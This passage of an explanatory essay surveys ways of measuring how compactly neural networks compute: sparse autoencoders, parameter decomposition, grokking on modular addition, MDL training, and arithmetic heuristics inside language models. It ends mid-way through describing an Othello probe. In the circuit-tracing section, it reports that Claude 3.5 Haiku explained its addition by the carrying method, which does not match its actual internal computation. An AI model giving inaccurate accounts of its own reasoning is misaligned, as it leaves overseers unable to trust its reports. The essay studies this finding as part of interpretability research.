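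Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, chose a language of features. For each token, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each list as a sum of a few of them. To send the activations, a sender names the active features and gives their strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the list. The cost is roughly

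bits per token ≈ k × (B + log₂ D),

where k is the number of active features, D the number in the dictionary, and B the bits for each strength.

For one layer of GPT-2, an existing autoencoder used 65 active features out of 25,000. Naming those features and giving each one's strength at 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. By the formula, this takes about 2,006 bits, nearly all of them to name the entry. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The ordinary autoencoder's code is the shortest either way, but it is allowed some error. It captures 93% of the variation in the activations, and the other two codes capture all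 of it.

They also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, with dictionaries of different sizes but the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries contained point-like fragments, and very large ones contained near-copies of whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that could be reused in several digits.

Code length can also be used to decide when a special case should have its own entry. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of inputs. Coding them separately takes 0.94 bits per input. If they are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs, and adding an entry for the combination increases the code length slightly, to 0.95 bits. If they occur together in 9% of inputs, the extra entry reduces it to 0.60 bits. A method that only minimized the number of active features would add the entry in both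 cases.

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of these totals because its size is fixed. This is reasonable for GPT-2. The dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, and using it to encode about 39,000 tokens saves that many bits compared with sending the activations directly.

A bigger limitation is that the score measures activations, which are the results of a network's steps, and not the steps themselves. Two networks that produced the same activations at one layer through different steps would get the same score.

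### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for mechanisms in the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes a network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to meet three conditions. Together they must add up to the original weights. For any given input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. And each must be simple, which means having a low rank. (A rank-1 component responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output.)

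The ideal score for an input adds up, over the components active on it,

α × rank + log₂ C,

where C is the total number of components and α is the number of bits of precision. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two rank-1 components that are both active cost 36 bits. Merged into one component of rank 2, they cost 26, because the description names one component instead of two. But the merged component costs 26 bits even on inputs that need only half of it, when a separate component would cost 18. Merging pays if the two are active together on more than about 44% of the inputs that use either.

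Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network had 50 neurons but computed 100 functions, each of which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. The functions were spread across the neurons, so no neuron corresponded to just one function. The method found a component for each of the 100. Switching off half the components barely changed the output if those responsible for the current input were kept, but the error rose sharply if they were among the half switched off. Some components also contained part of a second function, more often when the computation was spread over two layers.

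The method worked only on toy networks and often needed extensive tuning. In the worst case, its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. Braun and colleagues also point out that rank is defined separately for each layer, so a computation spread over several layers can have a longer description than the same computation in one.

The score is also hard to use for comparing a table with a rule, because it counts only the components active on each input. At α = 8, a store of 12,769 answers, each in its own rank-1 component, would score about 22 bits per input, while a single rule of rank 10 would score 80. The method can't simply replace a network's rule with a table, because the components have to add up to the network's actual weights. But the score is designed for comparing descriptions of one network, so a lower score for another network wouldn't show that it had a more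 compact rule.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues measured how much an explanation of a network shortens a proof about it. Each proof is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Without an explanation, the only way to get a guarantee is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Knowing the mechanism can let the proof cover many inputs at once.

For example, the attention step outputs a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Suppose each of the smaller numbers in a sequence is used in turn to replace all the other smaller ones. If the network gives the right answer every time, it also gives the right answer for the original sequence, so checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. A still shorter proof uses the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. It groups together all numbers well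 below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives typical results. The unexplained dimensions are the quantities that an explanation does not specify and the proof has to measure.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
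| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

Shorter proofs had fewer unexplained dimensions but gave weaker guarantees. The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. For example, proofs that assume attention depends only on the size of each number gave better guarantees for networks in which that was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

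But proof length is an imperfect measure of mechanism length, because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. A network can therefore have a simple mechanism surrounded by harmless noise and still need a long proof. A proof may also be long because researchers have missed something. For instance, Gross and colleagues couldn't find a much shorter way to check the copying step. They also studied one-layer networks on a task small enough to check every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model.

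### How precisely the weights must be set

The last approach can be applied to language models with billions of weights. It starts from the fact that a weight needs few bits if its exact value hardly matters. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same predictions. Consider all the settings near a trained network whose loss is within ε of its own. The volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets smaller, and λ is called the local learning coefficient. Picking out the region takes about

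λ × log₂(1/ε) bits.

If a model has two weights and both matter in the ordinary way, λ is 1, and a tolerance of 1/256 requires 8 bits. If one of the weights has no effect, λ is 1/2 and 4 bits are enough. For a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2. Setting the tolerance to 1/n for n observations then gives ½ log₂ n bits per weight, which is Rissanen's figure for stating the bias of a coin. Neural networks are highly redundant, so their λ can be much lower than d/2. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a two-part code exists that exceeds the ideal code length by about λ log n.

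To estimate λ, they made random changes to a network's weights while keeping them near their trained values, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. They then compared the estimates with a practical measure of compressibility, which was how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. They tested Pythia, a family of public language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. Models with a higher estimated λ generally tolerated less rounding. Over selected stretches of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

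This is weaker support than it appears, because both quantities rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Urdshals and colleagues left some training points out of the fits. They also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers.

Even a perfect estimate of λ would be closer to a storage length than to a mechanism length, because it measures the bits that remain after unnecessary precision is removed. This can help separate memorizing from generalizing, since a network that stores its training data typically needs more of its weights than one with a general solution. But λ is a single number and doesn't identify any steps. It could differ between the two skull networks, because it depends on the region around each one's weights. A difference would show that one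 network needs its weights set more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the two halves of the skull come from the same neurons.

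## When training replaces memorized cases with a compact rule

The two skull networks came from different kinds of training, but on some small tasks a single training run produces two mechanisms in turn. The network first stores the answers it has seen and later computes them by a rule. Its performance shows a delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving for vacation. They count the resulting compact circuit as a form of understanding.

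The best-known example uses the addition table modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights on 30% of the table, or about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. The network soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

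### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. Its method is like turning a pointer around a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Adding 100 and 50 moves the pointer 100 marks and then another 50. That is one full turn plus 37 marks, so the pointer stops at 37, the right answer. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn brings the pointer back to where it started.

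The network does this with sines and cosines:

1. It turns each input into the cosine and sine of an angle. The number 100 becomes cos(100w) and sin(100w), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many marks the pointer moves for each unit.
2. The attention step and the layer of neurons after it multiply these values and combine them, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
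3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the output layer computes the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and gives the highest probability to the candidate with the highest total.

A single frequency would be unreliable. At k = 1, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. This network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

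To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. They also identified ten patterns in the activity of the network's 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only these ten patterns halved the loss, and removing only these ten raised it to 7.6 bits per answer, worse than the 6.82 bits of a uniform guess.

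This is strong evidence for a compact rule, since the same few components produce the answers for the whole table. Other networks also used some version of the rotation algorithm, though with different frequencies. This held for every network that had weight decay and generalized, whether it had a different random seed, two layers, or 53 or 109 in place of 113.

### The rule formed while training accuracy stayed perfect

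Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. In one measure, they removed the five frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs. If that loss was low, the network must have been answering from memory. In the other, they kept only the five frequencies and tested how well the network performed. The training run had three phases.

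| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | It stores the training answers and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | The rotation circuit grows and gradually takes over the training pairs |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the stored answers |

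Training accuracy was perfect when circuit formation began and stayed perfect while the mechanism changed from a table to a rule. L(D|M) for the training answers was close to zero before and after the change. We therefore can't distinguish the two mechanisms by training fit, just as we couldn't distinguish the lookup table from (a+b)%113.

Accuracy on unseen pairs also jumped late, during cleanup, after the rotation circuit had formed. For thousands of passes, the network therefore contained a rule that its test accuracy barely reflected. The memorized answers probably interfered, since a memorizing circuit can also produce confident but wrong scores for pairs it has never seen.

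Both measures require knowing the finished mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed circuit and then apply them to earlier stages of training. It says they have done this most completely for grokking. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

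### Why a penalty on large weights can favor the rule

When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or any other penalty, their network kept its stored answers and never formed the rotation circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, account for this by what each circuit costs. A network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by giving the right answers larger scores, which makes its predictions more confident. Larger scores normally need larger weights. Training with weight decay in effect minimizes

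cross-entropy + α × ½ (sum of the squared weights),

where α is the strength of the penalty. If two circuits give the same answers, this total is lower when the network relies on the one that gets large scores out of small weights. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient.

Unlike the rule, a table has to grow with every pair it stores. The table should therefore need smaller weights than the rule when the training set is small and larger weights when it is large, with a critical size in between. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. These networks needed larger weights to produce a given score as the number of labels grew. In networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation algorithm, the number of training pairs did not affect the size of the weights needed.

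Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than the table, since otherwise there would be no memorizing phase. A simulation with two ready-made circuits, one right everywhere and one right only on the training examples, confirmed that efficiency and learning speed both matter. Grokking appeared when the first circuit was more efficient and slower to learn. Both circuits were lookup tables, so the theory concerns efficiency and learning speed, and a compact rule has an advantage only to the extent that it is efficient.

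The best evidence for the theory is an effect it predicted, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until every answer was right, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on this threshold. Because the networks had already learned the rule, a failure to find it can't explain why they memorized. They lost the rule when there were so few cases that memorizing them took smaller weights.

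They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs (83% in one case), as if they were using both the table and the rule. These runs suggest that the rule is much larger in a network than as a formula. Written as (a+b)%113, it takes as many bits as 11 stored answers, but some of the networks were still near the point where the table and the rule are equally efficient with 1,500 pairs or more, whose answers take over 10,000 bits. The comparison is loose because weight decay penalizes the size of weights, not the number of bits.

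### Grokking without weight decay

Other researchers had already seen grokking without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues call their reliance on it the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent may have a similar bias of its own.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer a different explanation of why networks without weight decay usually get stuck. A network turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the sum. Once all the training answers are right, scaling up every score by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer, and most of each training step does this. Eventually the terms for the wrong answers become too small to change the sum, because in 32-bit arithmetic adding a number below 2^−23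 to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the network stops learning because the correct answers no longer produce a training signal.

Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly. A network trained on 40% of the table modulo 113 had stayed at chance level on unseen pairs. With the new function, it grokked without any penalty while its weights grew substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, and the memorizing phase disappeared. One network trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

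On this account, weight decay helps mainly because it stops the scores from growing. This is a serious alternative to the idea that weight decay selects the more efficient circuit, although it explains less directly why networks lose a rule they have already learned (ungrokking). Both effects could be real. The new networks' test scores also rule out a plain lookup table, but they don't show that the networks used the rotation algorithm.

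Other penalties can have the same effect as weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 with either an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, or a penalty that favors low-rank weight matrices. Both produced grokking, and weaker penalties delayed generalization longer. With the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of squared weights rose even though the network generalized. But a penalty that favors the rule in one network may not favor it in another. Nanda and colleagues had found no grokking with an ℓ1 penalty in their transformer, perhaps because the penalty pushes a network to use few neurons, while the rotation circuit spreads over many.

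Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, isolate delayed generalization in a model that can be solved exactly. Each input contains one weak signal that always gives the right label, along with hundreds of random numbers unrelated to it. The model quickly fits the training labels using the random numbers and learns the weak signal slowly, so generalization can come late even without weight decay. Too much weight decay suppresses the weak signal and prevents generalization. If there are more random numbers than training examples, the random numbers alone can fit every label, and without weight decay the model stays at chance on new data.

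In the ordinary set-up, though, the strength of weight decay matters a lot. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths on a task modulo 97. No runs grokked at 0.001 or 0.01. All ten grokked at each of the four strengths from 0.1 to 1, taking about six times as long at 0.1 as at 1. Three grokked at 2, and none at 5. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also finds that weight decay is the main control on whether and when networks grok, ahead of depth and architecture. Pressure to keep weights small is therefore a reliable way to get the rule in these experiments, but a network can find the rule without that pressure, and its weights need not be small.

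### Two ways to add on a circle

Even when a network has replaced its memorized cases with a rule, perfect accuracy doesn't show which rule it learned. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms. The clock algorithm is the rotation method described above. The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

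On a clock face, for example, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line through the center, so the network can identify the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. The lines divide the circle into slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pair 11 and 5 adds up to 4 and the pair 1 and 7 adds up to 8, but both midpoints are at the center. In terms of scores, the two algorithms differ by one factor:

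clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor falls to zero when a and b are opposite. In a network without a working attention mechanism, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then restricted that network to one of its circles. It got 32.8% of the answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. One expects this kind of patterned error when a reused procedure is damaged. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because each circle fails at different values of that difference, and the full network got everything right. A single circle is a rule with large gaps, which the network fills by running several versions of the same rule and adding their scores.

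The architecture influences which algorithm a network learns, though networks using either one reach perfect accuracy. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which standard neurons compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock.

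Many networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have come close. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study.

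Whether clock and pizza count as two rules depends on how detailed the description is. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the networks it studied all approximate the same map. Each of the two numbers being added gives an angle, the two angles locate a point on a torus (the surface of a ring), and the map sends that point to the angle of the sum. On that view, clock and pizza are two versions of one geometric calculation. Anyone who claims that a network uses a particular compact rule should therefore specify the level of detail at which the network's steps must match the rule.

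### How many bits the learned rule takes

The rotation algorithm is short, but the network that carries it out may not have a short description. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how small a description the network had throughout training. At each stage they rounded the weights, replaced the weight matrices with simpler, low-rank ones where that helped, and compressed the result with bzip2, a file compressor. They kept the smallest file that encoded a network whose training loss was within a fixed tolerance of the original's.

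For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, the length rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization (weight decay or a similar penalty), the length stayed high and the networks never made the jump to generalization. DeMoss and colleagues conclude that a fall in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking.

The measurements support a weaker claim, that complexity falls when these networks generalize. The networks without regularization also differed from the regularized ones in other ways that could explain their failures, such as the numerical problem that Prieto and colleagues found. The measured complexity also depends on the compression method. Running bzip2 on the raw weights gives an almost flat line, because random detail left over from the start of training takes up most of the file. For addition and subtraction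 in networks with ordinary weight decay, rounding alone did not show the rise and fall in complexity. Adding the low-rank step did, which makes sense for a rotation circuit whose output layer needs only about ten directions.

The fall in length is more impressive than the absolute lengths. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than simpler methods. Their addition networks have about the same dimensions as the one Nanda and colleagues studied, so reducing their 32-bit weights by that factor would leave very roughly 200,000 bits. The table compares this estimate with other descriptions of addition modulo 113.

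| Description | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| The rule (a+b)%113 | 72 bits |
| The rotation algorithm with five frequencies, written as one line of code | 650 bits |
| The 3,830 training answers | 26,000 bits |
| All 12,769 answers | 87,000 bits |
| The network's weights after lossy compression | 200,000 bits |
| The network's weights at 32 bits each | 7.3 million bits |

On these figures, the network has a compact rule, but its full description is longer than the table the rule replaces. DeMoss and colleagues also found that none of their networks was compact enough for a useful generalization bound. They attribute this to large networks and a small data set. They trained their addition networks on 20% of the table, and with so few examples, the bound for error rates given earlier guarantees nothing unless the network's description is shorter than about 7,400 bits.

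A better compressor could lower the estimate. The rule would also take fewer bits than the table on a larger task, as happened earlier with the rule and its interpreter, because the network needs only one more angle for each new number. With 1,009 numbers instead of 113, a network of the same design would have about twice as many weights. If it compressed equally well, it would take about 400,000 bits, compared with 10 million for the table. So grokking produces a compact kind of rule, but whether that rule takes fewer bits than the table depends on how many cases it covers.

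### Putting model length into the objective

Weight decay is a poor stand-in for description length. A weight of 1,000 takes about 10 bits to write down but adds 500,000 to the weight decay penalty (before multiplying by α). A weight of 0.3172946 takes more than 20 bits but adds only 0.05. A more direct approach is to count the bits and train the network to minimize L(M) + L(D|M).

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) did this in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, using small networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. Their tasks included formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One of these, aⁿbⁿ, contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb and aaabbb. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain, but a network has to count the a's to predict where it ends. A counter works for any length,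 whereas a table of strings with up to 20 a's would fail at 21.

Networks trained on the MDL score mastered this language, harder ones such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and addition, often with perfect accuracy. The networks were small enough for Lan and colleagues to work out how they operated and use that to prove, rather than infer from test scores, that the perfect accuracy holds for inputs of any length. These networks come closer than the grokked transformers to being compact both in kind and in bits.

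Ordinary training can miss such a solution even when the network can represent it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, show for one simple formal language that the theoretically correct network is not an optimum of the usual loss. It doesn't become one when training adds an ℓ1 penalty or weight decay, stops early, or switches off random neurons, but it is an optimum of the MDL objective. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the language was aⁿbⁿ and the networks were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They failed under ℓ1 and weight decay even though a perfect solution was reachable by adjusting the weights.

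The usual loss can be lower for a wrong network than for the correct one. Suppose every string of a's stops with probability 0.3 after each a. In the training sample, 20 strings reach a tenth a, and 7 of them stop there instead of the expected 6. A network that raises the stopping probability to 0.35 at the tenth a lowers the loss on this sample by about 0.17 bits. Describing that adjustment takes more than 0.17 bits, so MDL rules it out, just as it ruled out the bias of 0.51 for the coin. Weight decay causes a different problem because it penalizes large weights. A network can give a symbol a probability near 1 only with large score differences, and these usually need large weights.

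Training can miss the right network even when that network is an optimum of the objective. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* notes that the earlier MDL-trained networks failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, because the search was too limited. The number of bits in a network changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent, which needs a smooth slope, can't minimize it directly.

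One compromise is to penalize a smooth quantity that tends to accompany short descriptions. DeMoss and colleagues penalized the effective rank of the weight matrices and added random noise to the weights, which stops a network from storing information in their last digits. Of the training methods they compared, this one produced the most compressible networks. But the penalty targets only one kind of simplicity, so it would also penalize a short mechanism that needed high-rank matrices.

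*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some training objectives for transformers have a much more general guarantee. Minimizing one of them compresses any data set as well as possible, up to an additive constant, in the limit as computing resources grow. The constant plays the same role as the interpreter's length in the addition example, and it could easily exceed the 87,000 bits at stake there. A transformer's training objective could therefore in principle reward the shortest total description, but the paper reports that such objectives may be hard to optimize effectively, and it leaves open how to train a large model to reach that description.

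### From toy tasks to large models

In the toy tasks, gradient descent can replace a table of memorized cases with a compact rule while the training score stays perfect. We can't tell from these tasks how often this happens in large models, which train under quite different conditions.

The long delay depends on repeating a small data set. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on freshly generated five-digit sums, it almost never saw the same sum twice, and its training and test loss fell together. The same design grokked when they trained it repeatedly on only 700 sums. Developers usually train language models on most of their text once or a few times, which is closer to training on fresh sums, so a language model could form rules without a visible period of memorizing first. Mechanisms may still develop abruptly without the delay, since training on fresh sums also produced sudden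 drops in loss as the network learned to predict individual digits.

Modular addition also has an exact rule that covers every case, and it is the network's only task. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic model to have many families of circuits, for things like spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Their explanation of the sharp jump depends on a gap between an inefficient table and an efficient rule. Many tasks have something in between, such as an easily learned shortcut that is right for half of the cases. On such a task, the same pressure that removes a table might leave a collection of shortcuts in its place.

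## Accurate prediction from many partial rules

A network can answer new questions correctly by using a bag of heuristics, which is a collection of many partial rules that each hold for some inputs and whose combined outputs give the answer. It needs neither stored answers nor a single rule. Test scores can't distinguish such a network from one with a compact rule, so researchers have looked for partial rules inside language models that do arithmetic, and inside smaller networks trained on a board game or on planetary orbits.

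### Arithmetic by combined votes

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four public language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J) answer problems such as 226 − 68. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where neurons in the second half of the network then build up the answer. This circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance on these problems, and each operation needs only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers.

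Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is highly active on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns and found that 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one.

Partial rules can combine to give an exact answer. For example, a model could compute 226 − 68 using three neurons: one that favors answers from 150 to 180, one that favors answers ending in 8, and one that favors answers from 140 to 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer.

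Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. The loss was partial because each problem fits several patterns, so other neurons still supported the right answer. When they removed neurons for all the patterns that a problem fits, accuracy dropped much further, and in Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

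They also examined versions of Pythia saved during training, from the first that was good at arithmetic to the last. The heuristic neurons accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism or that a rule was replacing them. In grokking, by contrast, the rotation circuit takes over from stored answers.

This mechanism falls between a table and a rule in description length, by a rough estimate. There are about 500,000 additions of whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, and a table of the answers would take about 5 million bits. If each of the 3,200 neurons takes 30 bits to describe, the bag of heuristics takes about 100,000 bits, while the formula a+b takes 24 bits. The figure for the bag is probably too low, because the neurons follow their patterns imperfectly and the model still makes mistakes.

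### An approximate size and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute trained to imitate them. The researchers can then see which of the substitute's features contribute to the answer for a particular prompt.

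In this trace, one path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit, because a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. When the researchers asked the model to explain its answer, its output described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the trace.

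The last-digit path is a lookup table, but a small one. It needs only 100 entries to cover every pair of last digits, while a table of every pair of numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The model also reuses the table's entries. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the year of publication depends on the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9 in a citation that should have ended in 1995, the year changed to 1998. The entry is therefore unifying in the sense used earlier, since changing it predictably alters answers in very different contexts.

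### Addition on several circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to a single method in some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. All three represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number's position on the circle of period 10 gives its last digit.

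To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with one number changed and then inserted the fitted helix point for the original number. This had about 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real internal state, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They conclude that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm from the modular-addition networks. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helix points to the last position, the next few layers combine them into the helix point for the sum, and later layers convert that point into an answer.

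Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two points, and they accept that the clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts could partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron's activity peaks once every ten numbers, one researcher may call it a rule about last digits and another may call it one wave in a trigonometric calculation.

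A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama 3.1 8B uses one set of 28 such neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When asked "what month is six months after August?", for example, the model treats August as 8, computes 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could have moved six places around it.

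The neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle of one period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of this work by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved, uses the example of 6 + 8. The sum is 0 on the circle of period 2, and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. These three circles determine only that the answer ends in 4, so the model needs longer periods or some other signal of size to tell 14 from 24. The trace of 36 + 59 shows a similar split between last digit and approximate size.

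Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large as correct. All the periods that the researchers found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same place on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to track hundreds when it counts months.

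The test also showed where some mistakes came from. When the model got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, the copied state still contained the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of interventions. The model had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month. However, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answers by moving the sum around them directly. Other parts of the model probably contribute to the answer too.

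### Enough of the Othello board to find a legal move

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and a move can flip the opponent's tiles. Researchers trained networks only on lists of moves, then found that they could read the board from a network's activations and that altering this internal board changed the moves the network predicted. The network therefore uses some form of board state. Another group analyzed how the network computes this state and found many local rules. These findings are compatible, because rules that each cover a few squares can together track a whole board.

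Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network also relies on the board when it learns something new. They called their test an inductive bias probe, since a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. It is easiest to follow with a simpler task from the same study, in which a walker starts at the left end of a row of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second position. The probe works as follows:

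1. Train a network to predict the walker's next move.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 sequences of moves with the label of the position they lead to.
3. Have the network predict labels for new sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 different labelings.
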